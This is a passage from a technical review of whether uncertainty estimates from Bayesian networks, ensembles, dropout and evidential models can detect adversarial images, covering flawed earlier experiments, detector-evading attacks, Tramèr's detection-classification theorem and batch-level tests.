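The first concerns batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, but at test time it should use fixed values. Smith and Gal left it in training mode and processed the clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches. Each image's uncertainty could therefore depend on which group it came from, which is what the detector was supposed to identify.

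The second error spoiled the noisy pictures. The code cut their pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, although the values ran over a scale of 255. This destroyed most of the content and made the noisy pictures nearly identical, and the network had very low epistemic uncertainty about them. They were therefore easy to tell from adversarial pictures. Suppose that noisy pictures make up half of the non-adversarial set and that all of them look more certain than any adversarial picture. A detector that cannot tell adversarial from clean pictures at all would then score

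$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75,$$

slightly more than the best AUROC in the table.

The third error was applying a softmax twice in the attack. A softmax turns a network's logits into probabilities, and standard attack software applies one before computing the loss. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax, and a second one flattens it. If a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 1, the second softmax lowers that to 0.23. Feng and colleagues found this mistake, which generally weakens the attack, in all the code they examined.

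The second softmax may have mattered less for cats and dogs, though. With only two classes, it rescales the gradient without changing its direction, so an attack that keeps only the sign of each component would take the same steps unless rounding turns the gradient into zero. The batch normalisation and the spoiled noisy pictures are more likely to explain the good result.

With the errors fixed, Feng and colleagues ranked the images by uncertainty, rejected the most uncertain ones, and measured accuracy on the rest. If the detector worked, accuracy would rise as more images were rejected. Instead it stayed flat or fell, so detection was no better than chance. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. They report no corrected AUROC that could directly replace the 0.73.

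The code of Carbone and colleagues and Bortolussi and colleagues, which measured accuracy rather than detection, had different faults. It averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. It also applied the softmax twice, and the logits were so large that many gradients were exactly zero. After corrections, the HMC network that had seemed nearly immune on MNIST was 11.6% accurate under FGSM and 2.2% accurate under 40-step PGD. A variational network's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 0.07% under PGD.

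### Four Bayesian methods under a working attack

Feng and colleagues then tested four ways of approximating a Bayesian network: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and two variational methods. One variational method fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, and the other fits a distribution over the functions the network computes. The attacks were white-box, used standard $L_\infty$ limits (0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10), and used the gradient of the loss for the prediction averaged over ten sampled networks.

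PGD reduced accuracy to below 7% for every method on every dataset, about the same as for ordinary networks. The remaining question was whether the networks were at least uncertain about the adversarial images they misclassified.

Each detection test used half clean and half attacked images. The detector rejected the images with the highest total uncertainty, and the share rejected rose from 0% to 99% in steps of one percentage point. The score, average selective accuracy, is the mean accuracy on the accepted images over these steps. If the attack always succeeds and the classifier makes no errors on clean images, random rejection scores 50.

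Feng and colleagues put a perfect detector at 87.5 and a completely inverted one at 12.5, assuming that accuracy changes linearly until half of the images have been rejected. But after a perfect detector rejects a share $r$ of the images, up to one half, the accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$. This curve lies below the straight line. Averaging the actual accuracies over their steps gives about 84 for a perfect detector and 16 for an inverted one.

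| Dataset | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Variational, weights | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | Variational, functions | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Variational, weights | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
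| FashionMNIST | Variational, functions | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, weights | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, functions | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

The PGD column is the strongest evidence against using uncertainty to detect attacks. PGD is optimized only to change the predicted label, not to evade the detector. Yet every score except HMC's on MNIST is below 50, so the networks tended to be more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. On CIFAR-10 the scores are close to the worst possible.

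PGD+ is a two-stage attack that uses 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to lower the uncertainty, while staying within the permitted region around the original image. It usually lowered the score further than plain PGD did, but for most of the approximate methods, plain PGD had already caused most of the drop.

HMC on MNIST is a real exception. PGD left that network with 0.6% accuracy, so images it still classified correctly can't explain its score of 63.2. That score is above chance but far from perfect, and PGD+ lowered it only to 60.2. But on FashionMNIST, HMC scored 47.7 under PGD and 41.3 under PGD+, slightly worse than chance. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and there is no HMC result for CIFAR-10.

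FGSM, a one-step attack, was easier to detect, although its scores need a different baseline. The HMC network still classified 21% of attacked digits correctly, so random rejection would have scored about 60, while uncertainty scored 86.7. For dropout on CIFAR-10, random rejection would also have scored about 60, and uncertainty scored 77. A detector tested only on FGSM, as in the experiments of Rawat and colleagues, would therefore have looked promising.

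All the scores come from thresholding predictive entropy, which measures total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues justify this by reporting no evidence that epistemic uncertainty works better, but the comparison they describe is the one with dropout on cats and dogs. Total uncertainty is also high for clean images that are ambiguous, and FashionMNIST has more of those than MNIST. A threshold on mutual information might have given HMC a better score there. The low entropy of attacked images limits their mutual information, but clean images usually have low mutual information too, and we can't tell from the table which is lower.

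They also tested foreign images, such as pictures of clothing given to a digit classifier. Without an attack, uncertainty separated these from digits almost perfectly, with scores of about 84 for all four methods. When PGD altered the clothing images to lower their uncertainty, the scores fell to between 15 and 20 for the three approximate methods and to 47 for HMC. The altered images now had lower uncertainty than real digits. A perturbation of ordinary size can therefore remove the high uncertainty of images far off the digit manifold.

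### Fooling one member or all of them

The earlier ensemble example, with two classes on a line and 10,000 perpendicular directions, shows how the good and bad results can both be true. An attack on one member made the members disagree, while an attack on their average made them all wrong together. Now suppose the ensemble has 25 independent members, each giving a clean point a logit of 2.

A step of 0.4 against one member changes only that member's prediction. The averaged probability of the correct class drops only from 0.88 to 0.85, so the ensemble's prediction is still correct, and the mutual information rises from zero to 0.057. A longer step doesn't help the attack much. A step of 3 lowers the targeted member's logit to −28, but the other members' logits stay around 2, with a spread of about 0.3.

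An attacker who targets the average needs a step five times as long to reach the boundary, but it moves every member. A step of length $t$ takes the logits to about

$$2 - 2t, \quad \text{with a spread of } 0.1t \text{ between members.}$$

| Step against the average | Typical logit | Probability of the wrong class | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0 |
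| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | −4 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.0008 |

After a step of 3, all 25 members predict the same wrong class. The mutual information is about a seventieth of its value after the small step against one member, even though the point is now more than seven times as far from the manifold. Predictive entropy is a quarter of its value for the clean input.

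A sensitive enough threshold would catch this attack, which has a mutual information of 0.0008, but only because the members in the example agree perfectly on clean points. Trained networks don't agree that closely. If the members' logits on clean points had a spread of just 0.12, those points would have the same mutual information as the attacked one.

The entropy column also shows that an attack that stops at the boundary leaves the ensemble as uncertain as it can be, while one that continues leaves it more certain than at the start. Feinman and colleagues saw the same reversal between their two versions of BIM on CIFAR-10. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) describes it for dropout networks. Uncertainty followed the strength of the attack only within a "low confidence window", where the prediction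 was beginning to change. To cover cases outside that window, the paper adds a second measure based on how close an image's features are to those of its predicted class.

At a step of 2, the entropy is the same as for a clean point, so no rule based on total uncertainty could flag the result, whether it flags high or low values. The attacker doesn't need to compute the uncertainty to do this, only to stop at a typical level of confidence.

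Many of the conflicting results depend on what the attacker targeted. Schweighofer and colleagues found that epistemic measures worked best against PGD, but they attacked a single member of their ensemble. Penrod and colleagues attacked an imitation of each model, and Gal and Smith attacked one sampled network at a time. Feng and colleagues attacked the average with many steps, and uncertainty mostly fell below its level on clean images.

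However, transfer attacks are not always easy to detect. The members in the example have nothing in common off the line, whereas real networks learn overlapping features, which is why perturbations transfer between them. The more the members share, the less it matters which one the attacker targets. Monte Carlo dropout is close to the extreme case because its "members" are the same network with different units switched off, so a perturbation that fools one will usually fool most of the others. This may partly explain why dropout scored 24.6 on MNIST under PGD while HMC scored 63.2, although the tests didn't isolate this effect.

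The example is also linear, so one long step is as good as many short ones. In a real network the gradient changes as the image moves, and FGSM's single step often misses the direction that would make every member confident. The step can change the predicted label and still leave the image where the members disagree.

### Newer results in both directions

In the most extensive recent test, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured CLIP's predictive entropy on 16 image datasets, ranging from everyday objects to satellite images and tissue slides. They ran three white-box attacks for 100 steps each: PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The perturbation limit was 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Average accuracy fell from 64% to a few per cent, and entropy also fell on most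 of the datasets.

These attacks targeted the label and used CLIP's own gradients. Because CLIP is a single network, with no ensemble members that could disagree, the result shows only that an attack can lower total uncertainty. In the example, a step of 0.6 against a single ensemble member likewise moves its logit from 2 to −4, which makes it more certain.

Lu and colleagues also calculate an epistemic measure for a single network. They treat CLIP's similarity scores between an image and the class descriptions as evidence, and use

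$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} = \frac{C}{\alpha_0 + C},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\alpha_0$ the total evidence. With ten classes, total evidence of 90 gives an uncertainty of 0.1, and total evidence of 10 gives 0.5. The measure is high when an image matches none of the descriptions well. An ordinary attack can lower it as a side effect, because making the image match a wrong description adds evidence. It therefore shares the weakness of predictive entropy, even though it carries the name of the quantity that is supposed to rise off the manifold.

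A small dropout study suggests the opposite. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated pictures of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets, and used the variance of 100 dropout predictions as the uncertainty. They give figures for one attacked picture, whose uncertainty rose from 0.222 to 2.454 under PGD with ε = 0.02, and to 5.614 with ε = 0.03. Under FGSM it rose only to between 0.278 and 0.555.

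These numbers are probably variances of logits, because the variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25. The dropout layer comes just before the network's last layer. If an attack makes all the values entering the dropout layer five times larger, the logits also become about five times larger and their variance becomes about 25 times larger, which is almost exactly the increase from 0.222 to 5.614. The probability of the predicted class could rise at the same time. The reported increase in variance may therefore reflect larger activations rather than more uncertainty about the class, in which case it would not conflict with the CLIP result.

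Even taken at face value, the uncertainty figures would be poor at detecting the weaker attack, FGSM. A noisy training image that the network classified correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839, higher than any of the FGSM values. Lekhak and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and caution that other attacks may not raise the variance. They don't say whether the attack used the average over dropout predictions or the network with dropout switched off.

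Glazunov (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, measures uncertainty in a generative model of the images instead of in the classifier. Foreign images tend to land in "holes" in the model's latent space, where there are no codes of real images, and so do adversarial images. Glazunov used this to build scores that separate ordinary, foreign and adversarial inputs. This avoids one weakness of classifier-based measures, since making the classifier confident doesn't automatically make the generative model confident. However, this claim differs from the one in the detection argument. An attacker who knows about the generative model can also include its score in the optimisation.

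### Detecting on-manifold attacks

The pixel attacks in these experiments could leave the manifold. None of the experiments compares how well uncertainty detects on-manifold and off-manifold attacks on real images. Smith and Gal compared on-manifold and off-manifold blends of digits, but did not optimise the blends to fool the classifier. Bekasov and Murray's attack stayed on the manifold, but their data were points on spheres.

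One could compare the two kinds of perturbation directly by attacking the same Bayesian network once through the input pixels and once through the latent code of a decoder. The two attacks would need to make the network about equally confident in the wrong class. Otherwise the more confident attack would have lower mutual information whether or not it stayed on the manifold. The clean images would also have to pass through the decoder, or a detector could succeed by picking up the decoder's slight blur, much as the cats-and-dogs detector could benefit from the spoiled noisy pictures.

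## Attacks on the uncertainty estimate and training that resists them

The third premise of the detection argument is that uncertainty stays high even when the attacker tries to lower it. Ordinary PGD already lowers total uncertainty in most networks, and Feng and colleagues' PGD+ usually lowers it further. How easily an attacker can lower uncertainty depends on how it is estimated, and several defences are designed to make this harder.

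### Adding uncertainty to the attacker's objective

Suppose a defender rejects every image whose uncertainty $U$ is above a threshold $T$. An attacker who knows this looks for a perturbation that satisfies

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad U(x+\delta) \le T.$$

Gradient attacks need a single quantity to minimise, so they usually add the two goals together:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell(x+\delta) + c\,\max\big(U(x+\delta)-T,\;0\big)$$

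The term $\ell$ is small when the network predicts a wrong class, and $c$ sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. A clean image usually has low uncertainty, which rises as the image approaches the boundary between two classes, so the uncertainty term can at first push the image back towards the original. An attacker can avoid this by changing the predicted class first and lowering the uncertainty afterwards.

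Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors in this way, including both parts of Feinman and colleagues' detector, and all ten failed. To evade the density score on MNIST, they first fooled the classifier and then raised the image's density above the median for training images. This increased the average $L_2$ perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing it. On CIFAR-10 they didn't need a special attack, because 80% of ordinary adversarial images already had a higher density score than their originals. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite with their own version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

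Dropout uncertainty was harder to evade. The detector made 30 predictions per image and rejected the image if their total variance was above 0.02. It caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack was not designed to evade it. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed to evade it.

They traced the problem to a mismatch in scale between the two terms of the objective. Their attack used logits, but the variance is computed from probabilities, which can change by orders of magnitude while the logits change little. In a two-class problem, for example, doubling the logit from 5 to 10 makes the smaller probability about 150 times smaller. So no single value of $c$ could balance the two terms throughout the attack.

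Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade the detector made dropout look like a fairly good defence. They then changed the objective to push the averaged prediction towards the most likely wrong class, which also makes the individual predictions agree. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* that this attack evaded the detector 98% of the time but needed a notably large perturbation.

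In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest perturbation that gave the wrong class a confidence above 0.95 and left the uncertainty no higher than on the original input. They attacked Gaussian process classifiers, each trained on 750 examples to detect spam or to distinguish between two digits or two types of clothing. The attack always succeeded, although the confidence was often slightly below the threshold, at about 0.948.

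The limit on uncertainty barely increased the size of the perturbation. Measured per input feature, the average was 0.053 with or without the limit for telling 1s from 9s, and it rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3s and 8s. One possible reason is that high confidence already requires fairly low variance in a Gaussian process classifier. In a common version, if the score has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the averaged probability is

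$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Reaching 0.95 takes a mean score of 1.73 when the variance is 0.1, but 2.33 when it is 1. An attacker who only wants confidence therefore already has a reason to avoid high variance.

These examples, built on a Gaussian process, also fooled Bayesian neural networks, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. But when examples built on an ordinary neural network fooled them, the Bayesian networks' uncertainty tended to be high. An attacker without access to a Bayesian network may therefore be able to fool it by building examples on a Gaussian process, at least on two-class tasks as small as these.

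### Attacks that change only the uncertainty

Ledda and colleagues dropped the requirement that an attack produce a wrong label. A doctor might use a model's uncertainty about a tumour scan to decide which results to check, so an attacker could do harm by making an existing mistake look reliable. The most effective attack Ledda and colleagues found pushes all the sampled predictions towards the class the network already favours. Uncertainty can fall from the start because the prediction doesn't have to cross a decision boundary. When they aimed for a wrong class instead, uncertainty rose as the label changed and then fell.

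Ledda and colleagues tested dropout networks and ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, using 150 steps of PGD and perturbation limits of up to 8/255. Deep ensembles were the easiest to make overconfident. At the largest limit, their variance fell to around $10^{-6}$, compared with around $10^{-4}$ for networks that used dropout in training as well as for prediction. This is surprising, since separately trained networks should have less in common than versions of a single network with different units switched off. One explanation is that an ensemble's five members never change, so the attacker can optimise against the same networks that will classify the image. Dropout switches off a new random set of units for every prediction, so an attack tuned on 30 predictions must also work on new ones. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble might be more robust.

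They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 foreign images from CIFAR-100 and attacked the foreign ones. Without an attack, uncertainty separated the two sets reasonably well. As the perturbations grew, the separation weakened until the detectors rejected familiar images before foreign ones. DUQ, which measures distance to the nearest class centre, became much less useful even when the perturbation limit was small. An attacker faces no trade-off with DUQ because moving an image's features towards a class centre both raises DUQ's confidence in that class and lowers its uncertainty.

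*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* tests attacks on a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units, limiting perturbations to an $L_2$ norm of 0.5, about 5% of the norm of a typical MNIST digit. Raising uncertainty on digits was easier than lowering it on images of letters. At the full limit, however, the attack on letters almost eliminated the difference in predictive entropy between letters and digits.

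The difference in difficulty makes sense for a ten-class network. To raise entropy, the attacker only has to make any second class as probable as the predicted one, but to lower it, the attacker has to make one class score higher than all nine others in most of the sampled networks. An attacker who wants a confident mistake on a digit has to raise the entropy and then lower it again. The experiment didn't measure how large a perturbation that combined task would need.

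### Towards the manifold or away from it

Having to keep uncertainty low could force an attacker back towards the data manifold, or the attacker could find regions off the manifold where the network is confident. Each outcome occurs in one of the earlier toy models.

In a Gaussian process with the RBF kernel, the attacker has to go back. Suppose the data have fixed the function everywhere on a flat manifold. At a perpendicular distance $t$, the remaining variance is still

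$$1 - e^{-t^2/\ell^2},$$

where $\ell$ is the length scale. A variance limit of 0.05 therefore keeps the attacker within $0.23\,\ell$ of the manifold. Since perpendicular moves can't change the predicted class in this model, the attacker has to find an error by moving along the manifold.

The ensemble of 25 linear classifiers gives the opposite result. Its predictive entropy peaks at the boundary and, further off the line, falls below its value on clean inputs. A stricter limit on total uncertainty would therefore push this attacker further from the manifold.

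For trained image networks, the evidence is indirect, because these studies measured the size of the perturbations, not their direction relative to the manifold. Carlini and Wagner ran the closest test, on a detector that looks for unusual values along the directions in which images vary least. It worked on MNIST only because the border pixels are almost always black in real digits, while ordinary attacks change them slightly. The 74 directions with the least variance, out of 784, account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the total, and an attacker can avoid changing the image along them.

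They then tested classifiers that used only the directions in which digits vary most, which forces the attacker towards the data. Fooling a simple fully connected network took perturbations nearly three times as large when it was limited to the top 25 directions as when it used all 784. But the limited network was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, and limiting a convolutional network in the same way gave no benefit. The 25 directions also span many images that aren't digits, so the attacks may still have been off the manifold.

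There is clearer evidence that regions of low uncertainty exist away from the training data. Feng and colleagues altered clothing pictures to lower a digit classifier's uncertainty about them. The pictures started far from the digit manifold and moved only slightly, so they reached low uncertainty without returning to it.

### Training a network to be uncertain away from the data

Malinin and Gales tried to remove such regions through training. Their Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of class probabilities are. The distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class, which works like an amount of evidence for that class. The average probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. Values of 90, 5 and 5 give the same average probabilities as 9, 0.5 and 0.5, but with ten times the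 evidence and so less epistemic uncertainty.

Malinin and Gales trained a network to give a sharp distribution for CIFAR-10 images and a flat one for CIFAR-100 images. They trained a second version to also give a flat distribution for adversarial images made with FGSM. They scored the detection of adversarial images by joint success rate, the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and escape detection.

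Many-step attacks that ignored the detector had joint success rates above 90% against an ordinary network and dropout. The rate peaked at 80% for the basic Prior Network and 15% for the version trained on FGSM images. But the basic version recognised foreign photographs very well, with an AUROC of 0.985 for house numbers. Malinin and Gales explain that its foreign training images were all natural photographs, and so lay on the manifold of natural images, which left it vulnerable to attacks far from that manifold.

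They also designed an attack to evade the detector. If the network gives cat a probability of 0.93 and dog 0.05, the attack tries to swap the two numbers, which changes the class but leaves the entropy the same. For a Prior Network, it swaps the evidence values instead. With pixel changes limited to 40 on the 0 to 255 scale and up to 100 steps, the attack reached its target class for almost every image on an ordinary network. It did so for only 45% of images on the basic Prior Network and 40% on the other version, and the detector's AUROC fell by only about ten percentage points.

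This result is encouraging, but the attack may not have been as strong as it could be. An attacker only needs a wrong class and an uncertainty below the threshold, but this attack tried to match the original evidence values exactly, which is harder. The evidence values can also differ by orders of magnitude, which may cause the same kind of scaling problem that spoiled Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout. Malinin and Gales call for tests with stronger attacks.

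### From robust detection to robust classification

A theorem gives another reason to doubt strong detection results. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier, though only for perturbations half as large.

Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for some image, meaning that it accepts and correctly classifies the clean image, and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within $\varepsilon$. If an attacker moves the image by up to $\varepsilon/2$, the new classifier handles the result in two steps.

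1. It searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of the input until it finds one that the detector accepts.
2. It returns the original classifier's answer for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image is within range and the detector accepts it. Any other accepted image is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the clean one, so the class predicted for it must also be correct. The new classifier therefore gets the right answer without rejecting any inputs.

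We can apply this to the Prior Network trained on FGSM images. At its worst, 15% of attacks succeeded undetected while the detector rejected 15% of clean images, and the classifier got 8.2% of clean images wrong. These rates add up to about 38%, so at most that share of images fails at least one of the conditions. If no stronger attack existed, a classifier could reach about 62% robust accuracy at half the distance, or 15/255 for a perturbation limit of 30/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 45.8% at only 8/255.

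Tramèr made similar comparisons for 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers. More likely, the original tests missed successful attacks.

The theorem doesn't rule out practical robust detection, because its search takes far too long. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to four brightness levels in either direction, there are nine options per number and about $10^{2931}$ images to check. A gradient search would be faster but might not find an accepted image. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier does. The theorem also halves the distance, so detection could work against perturbations too large for robust classification.

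### Making attacked and clean images agree

Two newer methods train a network both to answer correctly under attack and to give reliable uncertainty estimates. Both use Dirichlet distributions and penalise the network when an attack changes its output distribution. If this worked perfectly, an attacked image would have the same uncertainty as its clean original. The uncertainty would then be useless for flagging attacks, but the attacks would not change the prediction either.

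Lu and colleagues apply this idea to CLIP. They turn the similarity $s_k$ between an image and the description of class $k$ into evidence:

$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{s_k + 1}{0.07}\right)$$

Raising the similarity by 0.07 multiplies the evidence by about 2.7. The training loss includes the usual penalty for wrong answers and a penalty for the difference between the clean and attacked distributions. CLIP's image encoder was fine-tuned on a single dataset, using two-step PGD with a limit of 1/255.

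The training raised average accuracy under AutoAttack over 16 datasets from 0.51% to 30.58%, although another table in the paper gives the starting value as 5.58%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 64.45% to 54.17%. An earlier training method had already reached 30.52% under AutoAttack and 49.91% on clean images, so most of the improvement over that method is in clean accuracy. The uncertainty tests measure calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) and the detection of wrong answers. The attacks target the label, so the results don't show whether an attacker who also targeted uncertainty could make the network confident in a wrong answer.

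Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compare the logarithms of the evidence values. Their training attack looks for the perturbation that changes these logarithms most, so training covers attacks that affect uncertainty. They prove that if no logarithm changes by more than $\rho$, each class probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$, or about 22% for $\rho = 0.1$. Training encourages small changes in the logarithms but doesn't guarantee them.

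The task is to reject likely mistakes, whether or not an attack caused them. The main score, AUGRC, is the share of all images that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over every possible rejection rate, so lower is better. Averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, the new method had an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for TRADES-AWP, the best earlier method.

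AUGRC depends on the error rate as well as on how well uncertainty ranks the errors. If $e$ is the error rate and $A$ is the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones,

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{e^2}{2} + (1-A)\,e(1-e).$$

Solving for $A$ separates the two effects. The table does this for attacked images only, with the simplest of the four training set-ups.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC | Implied AUROC |
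|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.63% | 12.32 | 0.975 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.85% | 11.26 | 0.939 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 55.38% | 10.70 | 0.970 |

TRADES-AWP made the network more accurate under attack, but made its uncertainty estimate worse at flagging its mistakes. Sournac and colleagues found this pattern in several methods. Their own method avoids most of that loss, but its uncertainty estimate is no better at ranking errors above correct predictions than that of ordinary adversarial training.

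The high AUROC values may also make the task look easier than it is. AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image whenever all its attacks fail. If Sournac and colleagues used this output directly, the network's correct answers were all on unaltered photographs, which are easier to classify confidently than attacked ones. Their test attacks, AutoAttack and PGD, also try to change the predicted label. An attack that seeks confident mistakes could give a much lower AUROC.

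### Testing batches of images

*USAD* tests whether a batch of incoming images, rather than a single image, could come from the same distribution as a set of clean ones. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found that an earlier batch test missed their attack on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images. USAD compares the images' features inside the classifier using two statistics. One measures how widely the features spread across the batch. The other measures how the features respond to random noise, which is added to each image many times.

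Both statistics can detect adversarial images even when uncertainty does not rise. A batch is equally suspicious whether its features are unusually close together or unusually spread out, so an attack that makes the classifier overconfident can still trigger an alarm.

USAD was tested against an attack designed to evade it, which used PGD to fool the classifier and reduce the test statistic at the same time. The table gives the share of adversarial batches that each test flagged, with ten CIFAR-10 images per batch and a perturbation limit of 4/255.

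| Test | Ordinary PGD | PGD designed to evade the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 18.6% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% |
| Both combined (USAD) | 100% | 81.8% |

The spread of features was the better signal, but it nearly disappeared when the attacker targeted it. The combined test was much more robust, and with batches of 20 images it flagged 99.8% of the evasive attacks. Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to this result, because a batch test doesn't decide which individual images to accept.

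An attacker can still escape detection when most of the images in a batch come from ordinary users. USAD flagged only 35% of batches containing 40 clean images and ten adversarial ones, even though the adversarial images came from ordinary PGD. The test also allows false alarms on up to 5% of clean batches, and a harmless change in the incoming images, such as a switch to a different camera, could also trigger it.
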